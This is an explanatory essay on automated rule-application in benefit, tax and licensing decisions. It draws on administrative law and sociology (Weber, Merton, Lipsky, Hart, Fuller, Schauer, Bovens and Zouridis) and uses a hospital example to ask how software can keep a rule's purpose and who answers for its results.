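# Automated rule-application in benefit, tax and licensing decisions: keeping the purpose of the rules and answering for the results

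## What automated rule-application is, and what can be lost

Automated rule-application is the use of software to apply a legal rule to the recorded facts about a person and produce a decision, or most of one. Public agencies use it where they handle many similar cases, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit and at what rate, assessing tax and charging penalties, and granting, refusing or suspending licences. Often no official looks at the case before the decision goes out. The practice long predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, drew up principles for it in 2004, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) updates a guide for agencies first published in 2007.

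*Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025) compared the benefit systems of the EU member states and Norway and found that agencies rarely automate the assessment of a claim from end to end. Staff usually check the system's inputs or outputs, especially refusals, and handle atypical cases themselves. Norway has gone furthest in automating decisions. In 2023 software alone made 61% of its decisions to grant maternity and paternity benefit, 51% for old-age pensions, 26% for sickness benefit and 22% for unemployment benefit; by December 2024 the share for sickness benefit had reached 70%. Finland's social insurance institution fully automated about 3% of its 19 million benefit decisions in 2020, or more than half a million.

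Tax suits automation because the amount due usually follows by formula from figures that employers and banks have already reported, and a penalty for late filing depends on two dates. According to YTJ's *Automated decision-making*, a guide for businesses, the Finnish Tax Administration may decide tax matters partly or completely by automation. Licensing suits it only partly, because an applicant's age, fee and test result are matters of record, but whether she is a "fit and proper person" is a matter of judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission legislation, gives the decision to grant a licence as a typical exercise of judgement. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, automates decisions only in duties that involve no case-by-case consideration.

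### Four kinds of system

A rule engine is software that follows conditions people have written, and some rule engines decide cases alone. Nav (2024), the Norwegian benefits agency, tells claimants that its system collects information from the application and other sources, looks for other benefits covering the same period, checks that nothing is missing, tests the case against the criteria in the law, sets the period of the award and writes the notice. If the claimant does not qualify, the system sometimes refuses the claim in whole or in part and sometimes alerts a caseworker. Under Finnish law, according to Job Market Finland, a decision is automated if no natural person reviews and approves it.

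Other rule engines advise an official, who makes the decision. Dubois and Peroni report that in Slovenia the system fills in standard decisions on parental and family benefits, and staff at social work centres validate them. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, has a system that drafts decisions for its officers, and does not count this as automated decision-making. Although the legal distinction is clear, an official who approves every draft without reading it has in practice left the decision to the software.

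A learned model scores new cases using patterns it finds in past ones, rather than conditions someone has written. Agencies use the scores to choose which cases to check, such as those that resemble earlier fraud. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, distinguish such data mining from automation proper. The distinction makes sense because selecting a case for a check does not decide entitlement, though it can lead to such a decision.

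Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose, can extract facts from a medical report or draft a decision letter. Narrower trained models already do some of the reading. When a German parent claims child benefit for an adult student, a system estimates the probability that the uploaded document is a student certificate and checks that it covers the right child and period. An employee then accepts or rejects it.

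Automated rule-application in the strict sense covers the two uses of rule engines. Learned models and language models matter to it mainly where they feed a rule engine or stand in for the official who works alongside it. The difference also matters legally, because *Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people from the notion of an AI system. Dubois and Peroni note that the Act puts duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for social protection. Those duties would therefore seem to apply to a learned model that assesses a disabled person's claim, but not to an ordinary rule engine that refuses the same claim.

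### Rule, purpose, discretion, accountability

A rule settles cases by category. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, calls it an entrenched generalisation and gives the minimum driving age as an example. The purpose of the age limit is that only responsible people should drive, and the age of sixteen stands for responsibility. The limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches cases its purpose does not cover, such as careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. "Entrenched" means that the decision-maker treats the wording as a reason in itself, even where the purpose supports a different decision. An official who decides every case by the purpose instead is treating the rule as only a rule of thumb.

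Any rule will sometimes produce results that don't serve its purpose, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants software to respect that purpose. A legislature may knowingly accept such results, for example to stop junior officials from deciding for themselves who deserves what. So one bad result does not prove that anything has gone wrong. There is more reason to worry when these results accumulate beyond what the legislature accepted, or when the scheme loses a way of avoiding them that it once had.

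A rule's purpose is the result its makers meant it to bring about. A reader works it out from the text, the drafting record and the rule's place in the wider scheme. Schauer points out that the justification behind a rule itself serves a deeper one. For example, a rule for stopping wrongful benefit payments serves a scheme for supporting disabled people, and an agency can pursue the rule's aim in a way that defeats the scheme's.

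Discretion is legal power to choose between outcomes after looking at the circumstances of the case. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a statute's wording signals discretion when it says that the official "may" do something, must be satisfied of something, or must apply a standard such as the public interest. Such decisions are hard to program because the official decides how much weight each fact deserves, so the facts alone do not determine the outcome. Silkenat, writing about prosecutors, quotes Kenneth Culp Davis's broader definition, under which officers have discretion whenever nothing effectively stops them from choosing. By that definition, an unsupervised clerk has discretion whatever the statute provides, and software can remove this unofficial discretion as well as the legal kind.

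For accountability the standard account is that of Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He treats it as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify conduct, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or an ombudsman. The relation has three stages:

1. Information: the actor tells the forum what it did and why.
2. Debate: the forum questions the actor, about the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct.
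3. Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may have to bear the results.

Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is only supplying information, not being held to account. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because an agency could publish its source code without any particular forum having to read it or ask questions about it.

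Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so on his account a program cannot be accountable for its own decisions. Australian drafting practice is consistent with this, because the Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects a law that authorises automated decisions to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for them.

### The hospital example

A hypothetical disability benefit rule stops payment if the claimant does not return a yearly review form within 30 days of its issue. Its purpose is to end payments to people who are no longer entitled. Such requirements are common, since benefit recipients usually have to reconfirm their entitlement after some time, as Dubois and Peroni report. But an unreturned form is only a rough sign that someone is no longer entitled. The rule keeps paying a recovered claimant who repeats their old answers and returns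 the form on time, and it stops paying anyone who is still disabled but fails to reply.

On 1 March the agency posts a form to a woman with a permanent spinal injury. She has been in hospital since 26 February and will be there until 20 April. The 30 days run out on 31 March.

If a clerk handles the case, he finds her name on a list of overdue forms on 1 April. He may stop the payment that morning, and probably will if his manager counts closed files. Or he may notice that the injury is permanent, telephone, learn from a neighbour where she is, and set the file aside until May. The regulation gives him no power to do this. He has discretion only in Davis's sense, and he uses it to serve the regulation's purpose against its wording. The only record is what he chooses to write down, which may be a dated note of the call or nothing, since a clerk who has bent a rule has some reason to keep quiet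 about it. A colleague may stop the payment of a man on the same ward, and nobody comparing the two files could tell why the outcomes differed.

A rule engine runs in the early hours of 1 April. If more than 30 days have passed since a form was issued and it has not been returned, the engine stops the payment and sends a notice. The condition is met, so the payment stops and a letter goes to an empty flat. The man on the same ward gets the same letter. If the builders included a proper log, it records the date of issue, the absence of a receipt, the version of the rule, the time of the decision and a copy of the notice. That is a fuller account of the decision than the clerk is likely to have left. The log contains nothing about the hospital because the system has no field for it, and an auditor who compares the log with the regulation will find no error. But the agency can list within minutes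 everyone whose payment stopped on this ground, which it could not do by searching clerks' notes.

With an exception route, the engine tests whether a case is fit for an automatic decision before it stops a payment. If the case is not fit, the engine passes it to a caseworker and leaves the payment running. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes this pattern at a Finnish agency, where a matter goes to a human when it does not meet the conditions for automation. In the example, a disability recorded as permanent might trigger the referral. The caseworker finds out about the hospital, extends the deadline and enters the reason. The record then holds the engine's proposal, the ground for referral, the caseworker's finding and the override, meaning the official's recorded departure from what the software proposed. After a year the agency can count the overrides. If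 most of the people referred were still entitled, it has evidence that the form is a poor test.

This route works only for circumstances that somebody foresaw. Schauer observes that even when a rule seems to fit its purpose perfectly, a case can arise that nobody imagined when writing it, and a list of exceptions has the same weakness. An agency can avoid this problem by sending every adverse outcome to a person, though this takes staff time. Finnish Customs does this with customers' requests for review, which software may grant but only an official may refuse.

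The caseworker also needs a legal basis for making an exception. A hardship clause provides one by letting an official depart from a rule when its result would be unreasonable. If the regulation has no such clause, she must stop the payment even after she learns about the hospital. If she continued it, she would be bending the rule as the clerk did, though her decision would be logged.

Suppose the payment did stop, and the woman comes home, finds the letter and appeals to a tribunal. The clerk who stopped it can at least appear and explain himself, with or without notes. An agency that used the plain rule engine can supply excellent information but may have trouble at the debate stage, because nobody considered whether this woman should lose her benefit. The tribunal should question whoever left out a field for hospital stays, whether by choice or by oversight, but the log of her case won't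 show who that was.

### Law, organisation or software

Different failures could send the same letter to the same empty flat. The regulation may have no exception for good cause, in which case the engine applied the law correctly and an obedient clerk would have done the same harm. Lawmakers can write the rule differently. In Lithuania, extending a certificate of disability level automatically extends the benefit, so the claimant has no form to miss. Alternatively, the regulation may excuse late replies for good reason, but managers may have abolished the reminder call that used to reveal those reasons. Or the programmers may have left the exception out of the system. Calo and Citron describe American benefit systems into which programmers built the wrong rules, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) lists an Australian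 inquiry into automatic benefit cancellations under the words "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

When decisions stop serving a rule's purpose, the cause may be the law, the organisation or the software, and the remedy depends on which it is. Correcting the code, for example, does not help a claimant whose problem is the statute. The three causes are not always separable. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, software designers rather than caseworkers decide how a rule applies to individuals, so a choice about code is also a choice about how the agency works.

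Software can make the loss easier or harder to find and repair. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel counts a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation, and a rule engine does repeat a defect in every case the defect touches. But the defect sits in one place, so a single correction stops it for everyone, and officials can use a good log to identify the people already harmed. Much depends on whether such a log exists. In the American benefit systems that Calo and Citron discuss, claimants had difficulty challenging decisions because the software kept no audit trail showing the reasons for them.

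## Theories of how rule-applying organisations lose sight of purpose

Long before agencies bought computers, sociologists and lawyers wrote about officials who lose sight of a rule's purpose, such as a clerk who stops a disabled woman's payment because his manager counts closed files. They disagreed about the cause. Some blamed general rules as such, and others blamed the careers and workloads of the people who apply them. A smaller group defended formal rules and blamed the way agencies maintain them. Each explanation implies something different about what changes when a rule engine replaces the clerk.

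### Rules that become the aim

Most later writers rely on a distinction that the German sociologist Max Weber drew in *Economy and Society* (1922). Administration is formally rational when officials decide by general rules and consider only the features of a case that those rules specify in advance. It is substantively rational when they decide according to some end beyond the rules, such as fairness, need or state policy. If a benefit claimant in hospital has 30 days to return a review form, the formal question is whether she returned it on time, and the substantive question is whether she is someone the benefit exists to support.

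Weber admired what formal rationality achieves. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, lists precision, speed, expert control and continuity among its merits, and adds that fixed rules protect subordinates from a superior's whims because both must follow them. But Weber did not think an agency could fully have both formal and substantive rationality. He argued that formal equality before the law does little for people without property, who want officials to even out their chances in life, and that officials can do this only by looking beyond the formal rules. He also compared the judge in a fully bureaucratic legal system to a machine that takes in papers and a fee and produces a verdict with reasons.

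A rule engine is close to that machine. If Weber is right, it should make decisions more uniform and predictable without making them serve the scheme's purpose any better, because that purpose plays no part in the calculation. This prediction is modest and would apply equally to a conscientious clerk. It also doesn't explain how an agency that started with a purpose might lose sight of it.

That was Robert Merton's subject, in an essay that first appeared in 1940. He sets out four steps:

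1. An agency needs its officials to behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules.
2. Officials come to treat the rules as absolute and stop thinking of them as means to a set of purposes.
3. They then adapt badly to circumstances that the rule-makers did not clearly foresee.
4. The devotion that makes the agency efficient in general therefore makes it inefficient in particular cases.

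Merton thinks officials come to treat rules as absolute partly because agencies train them to be more devoted to procedure than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than it will ever have to. Promotion by seniority and a pension also reward officials who never break a rule, and a norm of impersonal treatment encourages them to overlook whatever is peculiar about a case. Merton had already described the general pattern in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), in which members of some groups forget the original purposes and cling to the prescribed conduct.

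Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, and the naturalization bureau ruled that the expedition had interrupted his. He had travelled on a ship under the American flag to a base in territory that Americans had explored and claimed. Merton presents the ruling as an extreme case of devotion to rules. But the bureau had a reason for it, because counting the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question outside its authority. To an outsider, goal displacement can look much like an official properly staying within his powers, which makes Merton's theory hard to test on single cases.

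Merton's mechanism depends on officials' careers and their pride in their work, so it cannot operate inside a rule engine. The bad results still follow, because the engine applies the rule's conditions without the purposes behind them and cannot adapt to anything its builders left out. Merton's official loses sight of those purposes over time, whereas the engine never had them. Goal displacement in the full sense, where people come to care about the procedure instead of the result, would have to happen among the managers who measure the system's output and the designers who maintain it.

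### Policy made at the counter

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, is about caseworkers, police officers, teachers and others who deal directly with the public. Unlike Merton's official, who follows the rules too closely, these workers cannot simply follow them, because the rules leave too much open and they have too little time. They cope by inventing routines, for instance about which files to open first and when to stop asking questions. Lipsky argues that these routines, along with the workers' decisions, effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

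*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials handled student grants before computers. They knew most of their students, sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers with poor accounts. In the same office, a girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials could do all of this because they were free to act on whatever they noticed about a person, so it would be hard to keep the telephone calls while preventing decisions like the one about sewing.

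If software takes this freedom away, both the prejudice and the kindness should disappear. Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, worries mainly about losing the kindness. She argues that officials used to forgive some first-time mistakes on tax returns and benefit forms, and that automatic application of the law leaves no room for this, which is worst for people with disabilities, low literacy or few digital skills. But Lipsky's reasoning also suggests that, even after automation, somebody still has to decide what open-ended rules leave unsettled, perhaps the person who types in the facts or the person who writes the program.

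### Why every general rule misfires

The legal philosophers focused more on rules than on officials. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart calls the clear cases the core and the doubtful ones the penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explains why better drafting would not eliminate the doubtful cases. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not settled what they want in the cases they never imagined, and someone has to choose when such a case arises.

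Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), went further and argued that even plain cases are plain only because we know the rule's purpose. If local patriots want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, does a ban on vehicles forbid it? Or suppose a law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who was waiting upright for a delayed train at three in the morning and had begun to snore. They also arrest a man who had settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. By the words of the law, only the passenger is guilty, though hardly anyone would think the law was meant to produce that result.

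Hart's penumbral cases, where it is unclear whether a rule's words apply, are a problem for programmers. A clerk can leave such a case until it arrives, but a rule engine returns an answer for every input it accepts, including inputs nobody thought about. Unless someone writes in a result that means "unclear, ask a person", the outcomes of these cases will be accidental. Fuller's point is more troubling because it applies even where the programmer had no doubts. In his example of a ban on sleeping in a railway station, a sensor that detects sleep would fine the passenger who dozed off waiting for a train and clear the man who had settled down with a pillow but was still awake, even though the code had no fault.

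Schauer, whose account of over- and under-inclusive rules starts from the same difficulty, argues that it can make sense to apply a rule even in a case where it misfires, because officials who decide directly by the purpose also make mistakes, out of bias, haste and ignorance. A rule is worth following if its errors do less harm than theirs would. In a made-up example for the disability benefit, 1,000 people have overdue forms, of whom 900 have recovered and 100 are still disabled. The 30-day rule stops all the payments, 100 of them wrongly. Clerks who look into each case wrongly stop 60 payments and wrongly continue 150. If a wrongful stop does *s* units of harm and a wrongful payment does *p*, the rule does 100*s* units of harm and the clerks do 60*s* + 150*p*. The rule is better as long as *s* is less than 3.75 times *p*. If leaving a disabled person without income is ten times as bad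 as overpaying someone who has recovered, the clerks do less harm.

Under what Schauer calls presumptive positivism, officials apply a rule as a matter of course but depart from it when the reasons against it are exceptionally strong. This requires officials who can notice an outrageous result without reopening every ordinary case. A plain rule engine cannot do this, and applies the rule the same way however bad the result. Coding a rule can therefore turn a strong presumption into an absolute requirement, which changes the rule's legal character even when the code matches the text word for word.

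### From the counter to the system

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, asked what happens to the officials Lipsky described when their agencies computerise. Their answer covers only large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They distinguish three types of organisation.

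| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| What computers do | Register data | Assess cases and run a virtual assembly line | Execute and control decisions, communicate with the public |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Boundaries | Strict towards other organisations | Strict within and between organisations | Fluid within and between organisations |
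| Law | Open, with ample discretion and one legal framework | Detailed, with little discretion and one legal framework | Detailed, with no discretion for officials and exchange between legal domains |

The student grants office passed through the stages without anyone quite deciding that it should. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which in turn determined what data to collect. Automating each step therefore pushed the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were in practice pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. A detailed Student Finance Act followed in 1986, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had judged applications. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves. Human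 assessment remained only for formal objections.

Something like Merton's goal displacement also appears here among the people around the software. By the mid-1990s the agency's own management thought its focus on processing forms had harmed service to students. There were many complaints, and staff disliked the conveyor-belt work. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines at first left its telephone number off penalty notices because it did not think the public should be able to reach it. Both agencies later moved towards being more accessible, so the displacement was not permanent.

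Traffic fines illustrate a different loss, that of discretion in individual cases. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central computer took over, and the fine became fixed. Bovens and Zouridis report that a missing sign no longer helped, because the law did not permit a reduction and the agency had no means of making one. The computer was only part of the cause, because the legislature had also moved speeding from criminal law, which required an individual judgement, to administrative law, which did not. This change suited automation, which in turn made the new law practicable. Bovens and Zouridis also find that agencies automate more readily where the law already has an if-then structure, where there are many cases and administration is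 centralised, and where managers who want efficiency support the lawyers and system designers.

Bovens and Zouridis see much to like in the result, since a program "will not look out the window to check whether you have come by car." They cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too much, an over-reliance that later experiments on reviewers have examined. The middle stage, where a person nominally decides at a screen, may therefore be the worst of the three.

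Their first worry is that system designers, by choosing definitions and settling what vague terms mean, have taken over the policy-making that Lipsky found among front-line officials. For example, designers of the student finance system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected that reading. Danielle Citron later responded to a similar worry by proposing what she calls technological due process. Kersing (2026), in the propositions attached to a doctoral thesis, makes the related claim that talk of objectivity conceals the political choices in a system's design.

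The other worry is rigidity. A decision can be arbitrary because it ignores facts that plainly matter, though people usually use the word for officials who play favourites. Bovens and Zouridis think that relevant facts can get lost in the move from paper to software.

To check the designers' power, they propose that parliament review the digital consequences of new rules in advance, that agencies report on their systems each year, and that an audit office or a separate authority supervise them. To reduce rigidity, they propose hardship clauses, panels of users who help refine the system, and a charter that guarantees citizens an individual assessment by a member of staff on request. They would also publish the decision trees online so that citizens and interest groups can check them and go to court. They rely heavily on this last proposal because they accept that a large welfare state can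 no longer account for its reasons in each case. However, publication alone would not amount to accountability in the sense Bovens later gave the word.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returns to the subject with two newer Dutch cases and finds the same pattern, with some complications. Computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The larger change was that the systems had become linked. A municipality registers a birth, which prompts a child benefit application, and the resulting decision prompts another agency to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. The tax authority's figure for someone's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it for their own schemes. Agencies also reuse data that mean only roughly the same thing in the new setting. The people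 who handle the systems regard individual judgement and interventions by citizens as disruptions and avoid them where they can.

The 2020 chapter also weakens the earlier proposal to publish the decision trees, because an agency cannot publish rules it cannot extract. In both cases the content of the decision rules was virtually untraceable. The programs had grown over many years, parts of the rules sat inside the online forms, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. Decisions had also become harder to correct. When an agency withdraws a decision, the law often requires it to act as if the decision had never existed, but some of the systems could not delete the code that recorded the decision, so staff could only add a note that it was wrong.

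The number of designers had also grown. The fines agency housed a small group of developers in a separate building and left them free to propose changes to management. Data analysts searched the records for signs of fraud and for ways to nudge people's behaviour. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve anything that went into use, so formally nothing had changed. Zouridis and colleagues say that nobody had yet studied systematically whether democratic control over these specialists had become stronger.

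### Does software remove discretion?

Lipsky thought the judgement in street-level work could not be programmed. He was writing long before programs could read a letter, so his claim needs testing again as they improve. Bovens and Zouridis thought this judgement had already been programmed in the decision factories. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested a milder claim, that officials who work with automated systems feel they have less room to decide and so enforce the rules more strictly. They call this the curtailment thesis.

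A survey in the autumn of 2018 covered the 1,153 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority who made site visits. Of these, 757 responded and 549 completed the questionnaire. Among these, 82 used a new system called INSPECT, which generated a verdict from their observations on whether a business complied. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. The survey measured three aspects of enforcement style on ten-point scales: the legal aspect (applying rules strictly and stressing sanctions), facilitation (explaining the rules and weighing mitigating circumstances) and accommodation (taking account of the views of others, such as fellow inspectors).

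Users of INSPECT were somewhat more legalistic than non-users, with a standardised coefficient of 0.097 (p = 0.044). They also reported less discretion (−0.086, p = 0.069) and, against expectation, more accommodation (0.109, p = 0.065), but these two results are significant only at the lenient 10% level. The two groups did not differ significantly on facilitation. The correlations imply raw gaps of about 0.4 of a point on the legal scale and 0.7 of a point on perceived discretion. None of the indirect effects was significant, so the results do not show that perceiving less discretion explained the stricter style.

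This is weak support for the idea that automation removes discretion. If it did, inspectors would probably stop weighing mitigating circumstances, and the survey found no sign of that, though with 82 users it could easily have missed a small effect. The survey also compares users with non-users at a single moment, so the two groups may have differed before INSPECT arrived. Perceived discretion was measured with one question, whether working with the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness, which is not quite about the software. De Boer and Raaphorst report no evidence for curtailment in the abstract but refer to evidence for it in the discussion. The system was also short-lived, because the minister stopped its development in April 2019 over its cost and poor project management.

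*Displacement as Regulation* (Raso, 2017) reports qualitative research on caseworkers in Ontario Works, the Canadian province's social assistance programme. New case-management software threatened to turn the caseworkers into data-entry clerks. They responded by learning to translate a client's circumstances into inputs that would produce the decision they thought the client's needs and the law called for. Their colleagues all knew about this, but programme managers, auditors and recipients could not see it.

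The law they were applying made some of this unavoidable. Collins (2016), who interviewed case managers in the same programme, describes complex and contradictory policy directives, and argues that strict implementation and citizens' access to the service may work against each other. When two directives conflict, a caseworker has to choose between them, however many rules she has.

In the hospital example, a caseworker could do what Ontario's caseworkers did and record the woman's form as received. Her payment would continue, and the decision would look in order in the log. This serves the purpose of the rule, but nobody can check it, and a caseworker could use the same method to favour a friend. Dutch research by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), which Zouridis and colleagues review, likewise concluded that technology had hidden discretion rather than moved it.

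The Ontario result depends on a caseworker entering the data. Raso and Adelmant (2024), in *Bureaucracy*, point out that software spreads administrative work among many more people. A British claimant of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, enters her own details online, and the software calculates her payment from wage data supplied by her employer. An employer's mistake can get her benefit suspended. Neither she nor the employer knows, as the caseworkers do, which entry leads to which result. Norway pays child benefit using government databases, with no form or caseworker. The evidence therefore fits Bovens and Zouridis better for system-level agencies than for screen-level ones, where officials have lost formal discretion but kept much of their practical discretion.

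### The case for formality

None of this shows that agencies should have fewer rules. Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, argued in *Red Tape* (1977) that nearly every requirement people complain about began as somebody's demand for protection. Taxpayers want proof that claims are genuine, and claimants want hearings and written reasons. People who ask for less red tape usually mean the requirements that protect others. Repairing the 30-day rule would also add requirements. An exception for hospital patients needs a definition of "hospital", a discharge letter and a deadline for sending it in. A rule engine has the advantage that it can hold many more such exceptions than a clerk can remember, but claimants still have to supply the facts that trigger them.

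Paul Adler and Bryan Borys were trying to explain a muddle in the research on employees. Some studies found that written procedures alienated staff and others found that staff welcomed them. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996) they suggest that the kind of procedure matters more than the amount. A coercive procedure exists to force compliance from people whom management does not trust. An enabling one helps competent people do the job and deal with surprises. Adler and Borys borrowed the contrast from the design of machinery, and look for four features:

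- **Repair:** users can fix a breakdown themselves, and the organisation treats it as a reason to improve the procedure.
- **Internal transparency:** users can understand how the procedure works and why it has the steps it has.
- **Global transparency:** users can see how their part fits into the whole process.
- **Flexibility:** users can depart from the procedure when the work requires it.

By this standard INSPECT was coercive in at least one respect, because inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to override its decision. In Ontario, caseworkers made repairs in secret, so managers could learn nothing from them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *SAMS—Social Assistance Management System* (2015) came closer to the enabling idea when it called for the province's welfare software to be easy to use and designed around caseworkers' needs. But Adler and Borys were writing about staff, and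 software that suits caseworkers may still leave a claimant unable to find out why her payment stopped.

Arthur Stinchcombe's *When Formality Works* (2001) gives the most general account. He treats a formal rule or document as an abstraction that people can act on without going back to the underlying facts each time. Builders, for example, work from an architect's drawings. The drawings leave out what a competent carpenter already knows, and someone revises them when they don't fit the site. Stinchcombe argues that formality works if the abstraction captures enough of what matters in the cases it governs, the people who must act on it can understand it, and there is a regular way to correct it. Critics of bureaucracy tend to pick examples where one of these conditions is missing and then blame formality in general.

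The 30-day rule does badly on all three counts. An unreturned form is a poor abstraction of "no longer entitled". The notice goes to an empty flat, so the one person who could object does not see it. Unless someone counts how many of the people cut off are still disabled, the agency has no reason to change the rule. Stinchcombe would expect software to work well where an agency maintains its abstractions and to do harm where it does not.

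### Formality without repair

On this view, the harm comes from formality without repair, and repair must mean more than correcting one case. Someone must be able to notice that a result defeats the rule's purpose, someone must have the power to change that result, and the people who can alter the rule or the code must learn of the fault. The Ontario caseworkers managed the first two, so a client whose caseworker knew the right entry got the right decision. But the rule itself stayed faulty, and it still applied to clients whose caseworkers did not know that entry.

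Fuller's argument supports a rival view, that no later correction can replace a person who considers the rule's purpose when deciding the case. If the repair view is correct, automated schemes with working exceptions, appeals and monitoring should serve their purposes about as well as staffed offices do, and paper offices without these safeguards should fail in much the same way as software. If Fuller is right, automated schemes should do worse than staffed offices even when the safeguards work well.

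The Dutch cases give some support to the repair view but don't settle it. Drivers were left without a remedy because the prosecutor lost the power to reduce a fine when the sign was missing, and Parliament could have kept that power alongside the speed cameras. But software can itself hinder repair, as it did in the benefit and tax systems whose codes nobody could delete. An agency that automates may therefore need better means of correction than it had when it worked on paper, just to correct mistakes as well as it did before.

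Repair has drawbacks as well. Every way of departing from a rule lets back in some of the bias and error that Schauer wanted rules to keep out, and staff must spend time on cases that turn out to be ordinary. Ranchordás tries to limit these problems. She asks agencies to consult people's needs when they design a service and, after a decision, to gather the information that the system missed and forgive honest mistakes under limited conditions. She does not want regular exceptions or individualised justice. Something must still prompt the agency to look again after a decision. If it relies on complaints, people who are ill or who struggle with online forms will often get no help, and the woman in hospital could not have complained until she got home and opened her post.

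## Deciding which decisions to automate

The woman in hospital would have kept her payment if her agency had never allowed software to stop payments. An agency makes this choice before anyone writes code, and it can choose to automate only part of a scheme, such as the favourable decisions or the cases with complete records. The right choice depends on whether the rule relies on fixed facts, whether the agency already holds those facts, and whether a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant.

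### Fixed facts and judgement

Sweden's general child allowance has been fully automated since 1979. Enqvist (2023), in *Striking the Balance*, attributes the early start to the rule, which gives a fixed amount to the custodians of every child under 16 and so leaves very little to decide. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency now also automates about 99% of its decisions on the dental care subsidy. But it automates sickness benefit only in part, because it thinks judging whether someone can work requires a detailed individual assessment. The agency has one of the largest IT departments in the Swedish public sector, so a lack of technical skill probably isn't the obstacle.

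A legislature can replace a question of judgement with one of fixed facts. Germany's Fiscal Code uses both kinds of rule for late tax returns. At first the tax office may charge a penalty, but not if the taxpayer plausibly explains that the delay is excusable. If the return still hasn't been filed 14 months after the end of the tax year, the office must charge the penalty, with a few exceptions, such as when the assessed tax is zero. Software can apply this second rule using dates and amounts already on file, because the rule doesn't consider excuses. To avoid the penalty under this rule, a taxpayer who was seriously ill all year needs an official to extend the deadline, which the Code allows even after the deadline has passed.

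Fixed facts are not enough to make a rule safe to automate, as the 30-day rule for disability reviews shows.

### What the agency already knows

Child allowance works well partly because parents don't have to prove anything. Software can detect when an agency's records are incomplete. Enqvist reports that some cases under every benefit at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency are not decided automatically, because the agency's systems stop when data are missing or look unreliable. A wrong entry that looks plausible is harder to catch. Enqvist points out that a rule engine always gives the same output for the same input, so one false figure can directly produce a wrong decision.

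German tax law makes errors in third-party data easy to undo. If an employer or another third party reports a figure and the taxpayer does not state a different one, the tax office treats the figure as the taxpayer's own. But the office must amend the assessment if the figure turns out to be wrong to the taxpayer's disadvantage.

### Wrong refusals and wrong grants

Suppose the records leave some doubt about a claim, and *p* is the probability that the claimant qualifies. If a wrong grant does *G* units of harm and a wrong refusal does *R*, software that grants the claim does (1 − *p*)*G* units of harm on average, and software that refuses it does *pR*. Passing the claim to an official takes staff time and delays the decision, which together do *c* units of harm. If officials always decided correctly, software should grant the claim only when (1 − *p*)*G* is less than *c*, and refuse it only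 when *pR* is less than *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 1, *R* is 10 and *c* is 0.2. Software should then grant a claim if the claimant is more than 80% likely to qualify, but refuse it only if she is less than 2% likely to. Officials also make mistakes, which makes referral less attractive and loosens both limits, but the gap between them remains. A date of birth can support a refusal at that level of confidence, but an unreturned form can't.

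Where few refusals would be that certain, an agency can use grant-only automation, in which software grants the claims that meet every condition and passes the rest to staff. Finnish Customs handles requests for review this way. If a coding mistake blocks eligible people, they wait longer but do not lose their income, and officials who keep seeing the same odd referrals may notice the mistake.

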